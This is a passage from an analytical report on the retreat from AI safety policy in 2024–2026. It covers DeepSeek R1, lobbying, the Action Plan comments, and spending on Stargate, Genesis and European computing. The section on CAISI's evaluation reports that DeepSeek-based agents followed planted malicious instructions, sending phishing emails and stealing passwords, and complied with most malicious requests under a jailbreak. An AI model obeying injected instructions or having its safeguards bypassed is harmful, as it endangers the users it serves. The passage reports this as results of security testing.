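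The reported chip time is believable. A general formula in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million hours for a model like V3, so DeepSeek trained efficiently but still needed roughly the computation expected for a model of that size. Comparisons with American costs are weaker. *LLMs4All* (2025) compares V3's reported cost with $50–100 million for GPT-4, but that range is an estimate, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023, when training methods were less efficient. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later open model, similarly argues that a single dollar figure hides the repeated experiments behind a finished model.

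DeepSeek may also have benefited from other companies' spending. It acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such text on purpose.

In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics exam, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. It did worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and much worse on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble getting access to the model from China, so the test conditions may have differed. R1 also had some independent support from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. On 24 January, it shared first place there with o1 and a Google model after an adjustment for writing style.

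David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accepted that R1 was comparable to o1. He put the American lead over China at three to six months in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares

Investors reacted a week after the release. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%, erasing $593 billion of its market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The Nasdaq fell 3.1%. By then DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store.

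The fall reflected investors' lower expectations for Nvidia's earnings. They feared that developers would need fewer of its chips, and that companies could copy the leaders for less than it cost to be first. Others expected cheaper AI to increase total demand for chips, an argument that Fortune (2025) connected to the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. Neither view concerned whether safety rules had held American companies back. The fall mattered politically because it turned a technical paper into national news.

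### The timing test

A release cannot cause a decision that came before it. The table applies this test to the main events of the turn.

| Date | Event | Could R1 have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness | No |
| November 2024 | Trump's election | No |
| 13 January 2025 | Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan | No |
| 20 January 2025 | Revocation of Biden's AI order, on the day of R1's release | Almost certainly not |
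| 23 January 2025 | Trump's order for a new AI plan | Very unlikely |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit | The speeches, but not the choice of themes |
| 23 July 2025 | American AI Action Plan | Yes |

The revocation is the hardest case because it happened on the same day as the release. But *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* (Lexington Institute) noted that it fulfilled a campaign pledge, so Trump had decided on it before the election. The order of 23 January (Roll Call, 2025) came three days after the release but four days before the market fell. Counting from V3's release in December changes little, since that also came after Draghi's report and the election.

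Trump's account fits this order of events. In a speech to House Republicans on 27 January, quoted by The Daily Wire, he said he had revoked Biden's rules so that AI companies could "focus on being the best, not just being the most woke". He then said he had been reading about DeepSeek over "the last couple of days".

The race with China was also a familiar subject by then. Kraus noted that in autumn 2024 a congressional advisory commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI more capable than the best human minds. He treated DeepSeek as one of several influences, along with Trump's election, industry lobbying and AI's commercial success.

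Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump donor, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union shocked the United States in 1957 by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. R1 produced a similar shock, but much of the American response came before the market fell. Trump had already revoked Biden's order and backed Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for data centres. Sputnik is also a poor precedent for deregulation, because the United States responded mainly with new public institutions and money, creating NASA and spending more on science education.

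R1 could still have sped up what followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bring some releases forward, and Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built the model. A government considering new duties for developers in February 2025 would have faced companies in more of a hurry than a month earlier. R1 may therefore have made the turn harder to reverse, which would not show up in a comparison of dates.

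### Opposite lessons from one model

Trump called the release a "wake-up call". But according to the Internet Governance Project (2025), when a reporter asked whether DeepSeek threatened national security, he said no and called it "a very good development" because AI would cost less than people had expected. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, Sacks wrote that the release showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order, which had "hamstrung" American companies without regard for whether China would do the same.

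Sacks's argument implies that a country in a close race should do without safety rules, but R1 is weak support for it. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Biden's order also would not have required an American company to report training a model like R1. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates that V3 took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly 3% of the order's reporting threshold, and that turning it into R1 added only about 5% more chip time. Sacks could reply that the order would have burdened American companies planning larger models, but DeepSeek's success with a small model was not evidence of that.

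The same arithmetic is a problem for supporters of Biden's order. If a model can match o1 with a small fraction of the threshold compute, a government that looks only at the largest training runs will miss capable models. V3's training compute was also below the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵.

People who thought that cheap, capable models made safety more urgent could cite DeepSeek's own researchers. The researchers warned that users could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, that its better reasoning made such plans more workable, and that anyone could retrain a public model in ways that weakened its protections. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Just before the Paris summit, Dobbe listed Trump's orders and the new Chinese models as separate developments, and wanted more work on safety.

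Observers also disagreed sharply about American controls on chip exports. Some thought R1 showed that the controls had failed, because they had pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected Washington to keep the controls, since DeepSeek had admitted that access to chips was its biggest bottleneck. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and might need another year or two to have their full effect. The consultancy ML Strategies thought Trump might tighten, loosen or keep the controls, and cited reports that DeepSeek had obtained chips through loopholes. If so, DeepSeek's success was weak evidence about how well stricter controls would work.

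R1 was used to support such different policies that it could not have determined any of them. Sacks cited it as a reason for the deregulation Trump had already begun, and he made the same argument 18 months later. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in blind tests of web coding. Sacks warned that America was "tying itself in knots" over proposals such as approval of models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Axios noted that American regulators cannot directly control a Chinese company's open-weight release. This limits what American safety rules can achieve, but removing them would not make the Chinese model safer.

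### Traces in American policy

DeepSeek soon came up in policy arguments. In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Adam Thierer cited coverage of DeepSeek and of Trump's "wake-up call" remark. PC Gamer reported that Sacks pointed to the narrow gap between Chinese and American models in arguing against Biden's rule on chip exports. These references show that people found DeepSeek a useful example, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

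DeepSeek-R1 is more likely to have influenced the Action Plan's support for open-weight models. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described that support as unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House wanted America to have leading open models "founded on American values" because open models could become global standards in business and research. That argument is much easier to make after a Chinese open model has become popular worldwide.

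The plan's section on open models does not name DeepSeek, but DeepSeek could plausibly have influenced it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, had helped write a submission to the White House for the plan and had spoken privately with its staff. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, he called the passage on American values and global standards the whole motivation for his "American DeepSeek Project", an effort to build open models in the United States. Still, six months before R1's release, Biden's officials had found insufficient evidence for restricting open-weight models, so the policy might have been similar without R1. If DeepSeek did make a difference, it most likely moved the government from tolerating open models to actively promoting them.

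The White House also told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, read this as a clear response to the growing popularity of these models.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its results on 30 September 2025. It had compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main findings:

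- The best American model did better on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cyber tasks it solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best model.
- One American model cost 35% less to use, on average, than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance.
- AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
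- With a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives.
- Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

The security findings deserve the most weight, because DeepSeek had admitted the same weakness. In DeepSeek's own tests on HarmBench, which measures resistance to harmful requests, R1 scored 35% for safety by itself and 89.3% with the filter DeepSeek uses in its service. Part of R1's low score came from requests for copyrighted song lyrics, which pose little threat to national security. But people who run the weights on their own computers have to add a filter themselves, and an attacker would leave it out.

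The cost finding concerns the price of using the models, so it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's figure for training V3. It also applies to only one of the four American models. GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1, so the comparison is weak evidence of how close the two countries were when R1 appeared.

Before CAISI began publishing results, Lambert had called testing models for national values a "slippery slope" that would soon become part of the quarrel over "woke AI", though he agreed that Chinese models often repeat simple official talking points. He wanted American developers to compete by making more useful technology. His objection applies to CAISI's count of Chinese Communist Party narratives, which depends on evaluators' judgement of what is misleading, but hardly to its tests of hijacking and jailbreaks.

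Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". In January, Sacks had argued against safety rules on the grounds that DeepSeek was close behind. If the American lead was as large by September as Lutnick claimed, the United States had more time for safety testing than Sacks's argument implied.

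## How elections, industry and slow growth moved governments

DeepSeek-R1 came too late to have caused the first decisions of the turn. In the United States, the most direct cause was the November 2024 election of Donald Trump, who had promised to cancel Joe Biden's AI order and did so on his first day in office. But France had begun resisting rules on advanced models a year before the election, and large AI companies were fighting a safety bill in California while Biden was still president.

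### Trump's promise and his advisers

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, within weeks of Biden signing his AI order, Trump promised to cancel it and to ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024). Delegates put the promise to cancel the order in the Republican Party platform on 15 July 2024, in two sentences between passages on cryptocurrency and space. Republicans called the order "dangerous", said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and said they supported AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The two sentences do not mention China or the reports that Biden had required from developers.

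Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI order a year before he chose David Sacks as his AI adviser and 15 months before companies sent in their requests for the Action Plan, so neither can explain the promise. His victory is also poor evidence that voters wanted the order repealed, since Fortune (2024) noted in July that AI was not yet a top concern for them.

Adam Thierer suggested in R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the promise was also a backlash against Biden for making AI policy alone, by executive order. That objection would apply even to a well-designed rule. Trump later made his own AI policy largely by executive order, so the objection probably mattered less to him than to Thierer.

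The evidence is clearer for the suspicion that "safety" meant censorship. Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz had some basis for it, since officials had used the word to cover misinformation and bias as well as weapons. Biden had also put provisions on civil rights and on reporting about dangerous models in the same order, so Trump ended both when he revoked it. Fortune (2025) traced the phrase "human flourishing" in Trump's January 2025 order to his campaign, and linked the order to warnings about "woke AI" from Elon Musk, then one of his advisers. Kraus thought this aversion might lead the administration to distrust any discussion of AI risk. By April 2025, Republicans were targeting groups that wanted laws like the vetoed California bill, according to the AI Now Institute, and Cruz had opened an investigation into one nonprofit.

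Several of Trump's advisers came from venture capital. Sacks had co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Vice President JD Vance had worked as an investor before entering politics. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that venture capital firms favored deregulation more than any other group that commented on the Action Plan. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI and leave developers alone until there was evidence of harm. True Ventures opposed making developers liable for what others did with their models, arguing that start-ups could not afford compliance.

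Sacks held similar views, but he joined an administration that had already promised to repeal Biden's order. He had more room to influence what replaced it, including the Action Plan, than the repeal itself.

### What the lobbying totals show

In *Generative Influence*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The number was flat from 2020 to 2022, rose sharply in 2023, and by 2025 was 168% higher than in 2022. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

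These totals do not show what the lobbyists wanted. Public Citizen counted anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once that year. Its *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* attributes only 30% of the total to software and services companies, and the rest to industries such as health care, media, finance and defence. A hospital group asking how Medicare would pay for AI scans would count the same as a developer trying to stop a safety law.

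The timing also weakens the case that lobbying caused the turn. Lobbying surged in 2023, when governments were promising the most on safety, and reached its record after Trump had already issued his orders and plan. At least part of the growth was probably a response to government activity, because companies hire lobbyists when officials start writing rules.

Individual companies did not all spend in support of the same policy either. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reported that OpenAI raised its federal lobbying spending by nearly 70% in 2025, to almost $3 million. Anthropic, which wanted more government testing, raised its own by more than 330%, to $3.1 million. Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia also spent more than in 2024, while Amazon and Microsoft spent slightly less, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. These figures exclude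 other forms of influence described in the same article, such as donating to projects favoured by the White House and hiring people close to the administration. They also exclude election spending, which AI groups increased in 2026.

Heavy lobbying did not always succeed. Overriding state AI laws was a dominant lobbying subject in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), but Congress left the override out of the tax and spending law it passed that July.

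### What companies asked for

The White House invited comments on the AI Action Plan in February 2025 and published 10,068 of them in April. NITRD's official page for the comments gives the plan's purpose as sustaining "America's AI dominance" and avoiding unnecessary burdens, so officials had settled the aim before anyone replied. About 755 comments came from organisations, according to the privacy association IAPP. The rest came from individuals, nearly all of whom worried about copyright.

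The largest developers wanted different things, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. OpenAI (2025) proposed that developers voluntarily share information about risks with the government, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, in return for protection from state laws on frontier models. The company counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later the company was lobbying against the California bill, the AI Now Institute noted. That was before the election, so OpenAI had not simply changed its views to suit Trump.

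Google also wanted Washington to override state rules on frontier models, and asked for export controls that would still let American companies sell AI services abroad, according to Google's summary. It argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. Meta used most of its submission to defend open-weight models, which it feared the government might restrict. It also asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted material was legal. Microsoft and IBM wrote more about trust. Microsoft wanted proper funding for the standards agency NIST, while IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory outside audits.

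Anthropic was the main exception on safety. Anthropic (2025) asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, give it classified computing for tests and tighten controls on chip exports. The company disclosed that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. It proposed requiring developers to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that such risks existed, a more conditional request than the call for mandatory evaluations that Carvão and colleagues describe. Anthropic also wanted faster building, including 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

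Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* argued that Anthropic was presenting safety as national security to make it acceptable to Trump's officials. The columnist disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, but the company's submission supports his reading. Almost every risk in it involves weapons, theft or foreign adversaries. OpenAI also adapted its language, opening its submission with quotations from Trump's order and Vance's Paris speech.

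| Request | Who made it | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More power and faster permits for data centres | Amazon, Anthropic and others | Recommended |
| Support for open-weight models | Meta, IBM | Recommended |
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms | No override, but a threat to limit states' funding |
| Government tests for security risks | Anthropic, and OpenAI if voluntary | CAISI to test in partnership with developers |
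| Compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risk | Anthropic | Absent |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted material | OpenAI, Meta, Google | Absent, though Trump supported it in a speech |
| Federal privacy law | Many organisations | Absent |
| Limits on high-risk uses | Many organisations | Absent |
| Action against "woke AI" | Few organisations | A top priority |

### Why a match does not prove influence

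The table shows that companies got much of what they wanted, but it doesn't prove that their requests were the reason. With hundreds of organisations making requests, almost any plan would have pleased some of them. After the plan came out, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, and OpenAI could have pointed to the same voluntary tests as a success.

Companies also base their requests partly on what they expect to get. Trump had revoked Biden's order and Vance had given his Paris speech before the comments were due, so companies that asked for light regulation were asking for something officials had already promised. Abiri suggests that companies and politicians also agreed because the story of a race with China was useful to both. It gave companies an argument against oversight and politicians a simple message, so neither had to persuade the other.

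Research on federal rules supports this caution. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that found at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain, though other studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence. The paper also examines 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and finds that businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. This is evidence against the idea that companies win by submitting large amounts of research in public comments, but it doesn't rule out influence in private meetings. Officials must consider comments before they issue a binding rule, but Trump's staff could ignore comments on the Action Plan because it was only advice.

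Better evidence of company influence would be an official who changed position after hearing from a company, or a draft that changed after a meeting with one. The closest case in the plan is open-weight models, because some of Trump's officials had doubts about them and the outcome was not settled in advance. Meta's arguments may have helped, but so may DeepSeek's success. Companies had little to do with the provisions on "woke AI", which few organisations had requested and which Trump had been promising in some form since 2023.

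### France, Mistral and the need for growth

France changed its position while Biden was president. In early to mid-2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. By late 2023, Kraus writes, it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules on those models. Within weeks of supporting the Bletchley Declaration, the three governments argued in a joint paper for voluntary self-regulation, so that Europe could compete in "the global race of AI".

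Between the two positions, OpenAI released ChatGPT and France gained a leading AI company, Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023. One of Mistral's co-founders, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs and a founding member of Emmanuel Macron's party. He warned that high compliance costs under the AI Act "could kill Mistral". His access to the government makes influence plausible, but Macron had supported French start-ups since 2017 and might have reached the same view without him. The connection also does little to explain the positions of Germany and Italy. EU lawmakers kept binding duties for general-purpose models despite the three governments' opposition.

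Weak growth made the economic argument for AI attractive to European governments. British and European productivity had grown slowly since the 2008 financial crisis, and in a 2024 report Mario Draghi warned that Europe would miss the gains from AI as it had missed those from the internet. Governments could also hope that AI would bring in more tax revenue without higher tax rates. In Britain, Labour took office in July 2024 with growth as its first priority. Ministers published the AI opportunities plan about six months after taking office, but after more than two years in government they still had not introduced their promised law on the most powerful models.

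Investors gave governments another reason to hurry. By mid-2025, OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, and governments in Europe, the United States and China were trying to mobilise hundreds of billions of dollars for AI projects. According to figures Kraus cites, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China 15%, so other countries could easily believe they had little time to catch up.

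A desire for growth leads to weaker safety rules only if a government also believes that the rules reduce growth. The French government believed this by late 2023, on weak evidence.

### American influence or a shared motive?

Some observers attribute the turn mainly to Trump, whose government threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules and stopped leading international work on safety. Others emphasise many governments' shared desire to get richer from AI and avoid falling behind. Kraus gives weight to both. The shared motive fits the dates better for France in 2023, Draghi's report and Britain's opportunities plan, since the first two came before Trump's victory and the British plan was begun before it.

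Officials in Washington had the same motive before the election. The AI Now Institute interpreted an October 2024 speech by Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, as presenting the government as an enabler of frontier AI companies. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed a major state AI law in 2024 and a year later supported a federal moratorium on such laws. A Democratic president might therefore also have put more emphasis on investment. But neither example suggests that a Democratic president would have ended the reports on dangerous models, and the change of president explains that decision much better.

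The causes of Britain's decisions in February 2025 are less clear. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, and renamed its safety institute three days after the summit. The timing is consistent with American influence, but British ministers gave their own reasons for both decisions, and they could have worried about losing access to American models without a threat from Trump.

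American pressure may even have slowed the EU's retreat. The AI Now Institute thought European politicians were reluctant to weaken their laws openly because doing so would look like giving in to Washington. It also cited the success of right-wing parties in European elections, which may have had causes other than Trump or AI companies.

American influence is most plausible as an explanation for the shift at the G7, whose members must agree on their statements. When Canada hosted the 2025 summit, Trump had imposed tariffs on its exports and talked of annexing it, so Canadian leaders had good reason to avoid a dispute over AI safety as well. Two years earlier, the United States had pushed the group toward safety. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, said the G7's 2023 code of conduct was "built heavily upon" promises that companies had made to Biden's White House.

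## What governments spent and built

After 2024, politicians announced far larger sums for AI than they ever had for AI safety. Their totals mix private investment that companies announced alongside a politician, public money promised, public money spent, and computing capacity in operation. These four quantities can differ greatly for the same project, and only the public money measures a government's own contribution.

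### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, the day after he revoked Joe Biden's AI order, Donald Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank at the White House. They announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The money was to come from the companies and their investors. Trump offered help with electricity supplies but announced no federal funding.

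While the first site was under construction, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* cited a report that the joint venture had not yet signed a contract and that Oracle and OpenAI were going ahead without their partner SoftBank.

By April 2026 Stargate had seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and company filings. The planned capacity is close to New York City's peak electricity demand. Only one site, at Abilene in Texas, was running. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings there, with 618 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by 1 November, bringing the total to 824 megawatts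 and the capital cost to $31.2 billion. Abilene therefore accounts for about 6% of the announced money and, counting cooling and other uses of power, about an eighth of the planned capacity.

These two shares differ because the planned sites would cost less than $500 billion at present prices. Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene and two other Texas sites imply $26–27 billion per gigawatt of total power. At that rate, all seven sites would cost roughly $250 billion. Newer chips may cost more and the companies may add sites, but the $500 billion figure is a poor guide to what they have planned in detail.

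Builders started clearing land at Abilene in May 2024, while Biden was president. It was the only site operating by the summer of 2026. The turn toward AI opportunity may have helped the later sites, but it cannot explain why companies began this one.

Capacity in operation is hard to measure too. In September 2025, Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) described Abilene as operational and able to deliver 5.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI puts the capacity running that month at 103 megawatts, less than a fiftieth of that. Epoch AI also had to correct its own figure for April 2026. It first reported 0.6 gigawatts in operation, then halved the figure within a week because two of the four buildings that looked finished from above were not yet running. Abilene also went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of faults in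 power and cooling equipment, according to reporting cited in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

### Permits and federal land

Biden had also wanted data centres built quickly. In Executive Order 14141, signed six days before he left office, he told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land for them and required developers to supply clean electricity. On 23 July 2025 Trump replaced that order with Executive Order 14318, which kept the use of federal land but dropped the clean electricity requirement. He told agencies to simplify environmental reviews for large projects, generally those needing at least $500 million of investment or more than 100 megawatts of new power. He also told the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants or tax incentives, but did not specify an amount.

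The next day the Energy Department chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, from 16 candidates it had identified by April, MeriTalk reported. By October 2025 the department had invited proposals from developers for three of the four, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). Public support in the form of federal land and faster permits hardly appears in a budget, so spending totals understate this part of the turn. Local opposition and equipment shortages can still delay a project that has all its federal permits.

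### How the Genesis Mission works

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It is a programme to use AI in scientific research, with the aim of doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Energy Department runs it because the department owns 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers.

The programme's main product is a shared platform that connects those computers with experimental equipment, AI models and federal data. Scientists train a model on the data, use it to predict which material or molecule is worth making, and then make and measure it, in some cases with robots. The measurements go back into the model, which improves the next prediction. Much of the data already exists in separate agencies, and the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*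 (2026) describes what officials want to combine:

- Health records and genetic data from the Million Veteran Program would go to the Energy Department's supercomputers, to train models that detect disease earlier.
- NASA would contribute more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft.
- Health researchers would combine long-running patient studies with measurements of chemicals in the environment, to look for causes of chronic disease.
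- Military and nuclear laboratories would use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon components.

The results so far are mostly tools. The Department of Energy has released scientific models with open weights and software for building AI systems, and more than 450 people attended an event to connect their work to the platform. In *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the programme, said that making existing data usable for AI still required a "huge amount of effort". It is too early to judge the programme against its ten-year aim, because it is only a year old and the department chose most of its research projects in July 2026.

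### Genesis money, from promise to computer

The private contribution to Genesis is mostly in kind. Companies and other partners had committed more than $800 million by July 2026, and industry's total had reached $2.5 billion by November. That total included computing time, access to models and "tokens", the units in which companies charge for using a model. A company that values its own services at list price can report a donation much larger than what it cost to provide.

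The public promises are larger. In July the White House announced more than $5 billion from over 15 agencies, including funding not yet awarded. Skinner (2026) reports that this includes $400 million over four years from the National Science Foundation for 20 automated laboratories and over $1.3 billion that the Defense Department planned for the 2027 fiscal year. Skinner also wrote that 278 Energy Department research projects would share up to $5 billion, but the White House gave that figure as the total for all the agencies.

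Promises for 2027 also depended on Congress. Wilkinson reported that both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft instead allowed about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. By late November Congress had approved neither amount, and the department was operating at the previous year's funding level.

It is least clear how much public money has reached researchers. Trump committed no funding in the order itself, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted. The Energy Department announced $320 million in December 2025, offered $293 million in March 2026 and awarded $159 million to 12 projects in October, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Adding these figures could count some money twice, because the October awards may come out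 of the money offered in March. The figures are also for awards, which researchers usually spend over several years.

Some of the money may not be new. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, found older programmes in the December package, including $79 million for a long-running scientific computing scheme and $16 million for a fusion experiment. He understands that the March money was taken from other research budgets, and that the offices that lost it were then invited to compete for it. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds. The older programmes in the December package support Lockwood at least in part. If he is also right about March, Genesis reflects a change in the government's research priorities more than an increase in its spending.

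One new machine, Lux at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was working by November 2026, when it ranked fourteenth among the world's fastest supercomputers. It is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the chip company AMD and the Energy Department, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). The laboratory's computing centre, OLCF, lists just over 4,000 AI chips in Lux and reserves only half of the machine's time for Genesis. The other half is for paying users, including AMD. Nvidia and Oracle are working with Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, on two larger systems, one with 10,000 chips and one with 100,000. *Genesis Mission*, from Argonne's computing centre, ALCF, describes both as in the early stages of development.

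After a year, $5 billion of public promises and $2.5 billion from industry had produced several hundred million dollars of awards and half the use of one new computer. That pace is normal for public research, but it means Genesis cannot yet have done much to speed up science.

### Britain's Growth Zones and public computers

British ministers relied on private money for most of their data centres. Matt Clifford had proposed faster planning and access to power for AI Growth Zones, and ministers plan to add cheaper electricity from 2027. The discount could reach £24 per megawatt-hour, according to AI CERTs, a training company. At that rate, a data centre using 100 megawatts continuously would receive a subsidy of about £21 million a year, which the headline investment figures do not include.

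In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government had confirmed four AI Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, north-east England, and north and south Wales. Lanarkshire in Scotland became the fifth on 29 January, with £8.2 billion of expected investment. The government counted all five in its one-year report on the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reported freedom of information data suggesting that the zones had not yet sped up planning. Search Acumen, a property data company, wanted the government to publish standard data on each zone's projects so that outsiders could check their progress.

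In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of technology projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, that its Conservative predecessors had promised but, ministers said, never funded. Ten months later Labour revived the Edinburgh machine with £750 million. It also promised about £1 billion for the twentyfold expansion of public computing that Clifford had recommended. Totals based only on announcements would count the Edinburgh computer twice, though it had not been built when either announcement was made.

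Smaller projects have moved faster. CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan 2026 progress report* lists £36 million to increase the capacity of Cambridge University's supercomputer sixfold. At Culham in Oxfordshire, the first Growth Zone, the government is paying £45 million for Sunrise, a supercomputer for fusion research. The UK Atomic Energy Authority's *£45 million for UK’s first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy* gave June 2026 as the target for starting it up, while Culham Campus's *£45 million ‘Sunrise’ AI supercomputer to power new AI Growth Zone* (2026) gives October.

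### The sums announced in Paris

Emmanuel Macron began the Paris summit in February 2025 by announcing €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. Nearly all of it was private or foreign, including €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. One of the largest projects, a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju near Paris, is not due to begin operating until 2028.

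At the same summit, Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, which the European Commission described as a plan to mobilise €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the other €50 billion was to be public money. The Commission said its first contributions would come from existing EU programmes, so at least part of the public share was also relabelled.

InvestAI includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which European companies and researchers could use to train very large models. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries. The EU changed its supercomputing law to let it fund such centres only in January 2026, eleven months after the summit. It can now pay less than half the cost of building one, and national governments and private investors must pay the rest.

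Europe does have large public computers, but governments started them before the turn:

| Site | Who pays | Announced or begun | AI chips | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Private companies | 2024 | About 400,000 | In stages from September 2025 |
| JUPITER, Germany | EU and German governments | 2022 | About 24,000 | September 2025 |
| Isambard-AI, England | British government | 2023 | 5,448 | July 2025 |
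| Lux, Tennessee | US government and AMD | 2025 | Just over 4,000 | By November 2026 |

The chips differ in type, so the counts are only roughly comparable, but Lux is the smallest of these systems and the only one that a government announced after the turn. Rishi Sunak's government announced the funding for Isambard-AI before the turn, at the Bletchley safety summit.

### Chips as an export

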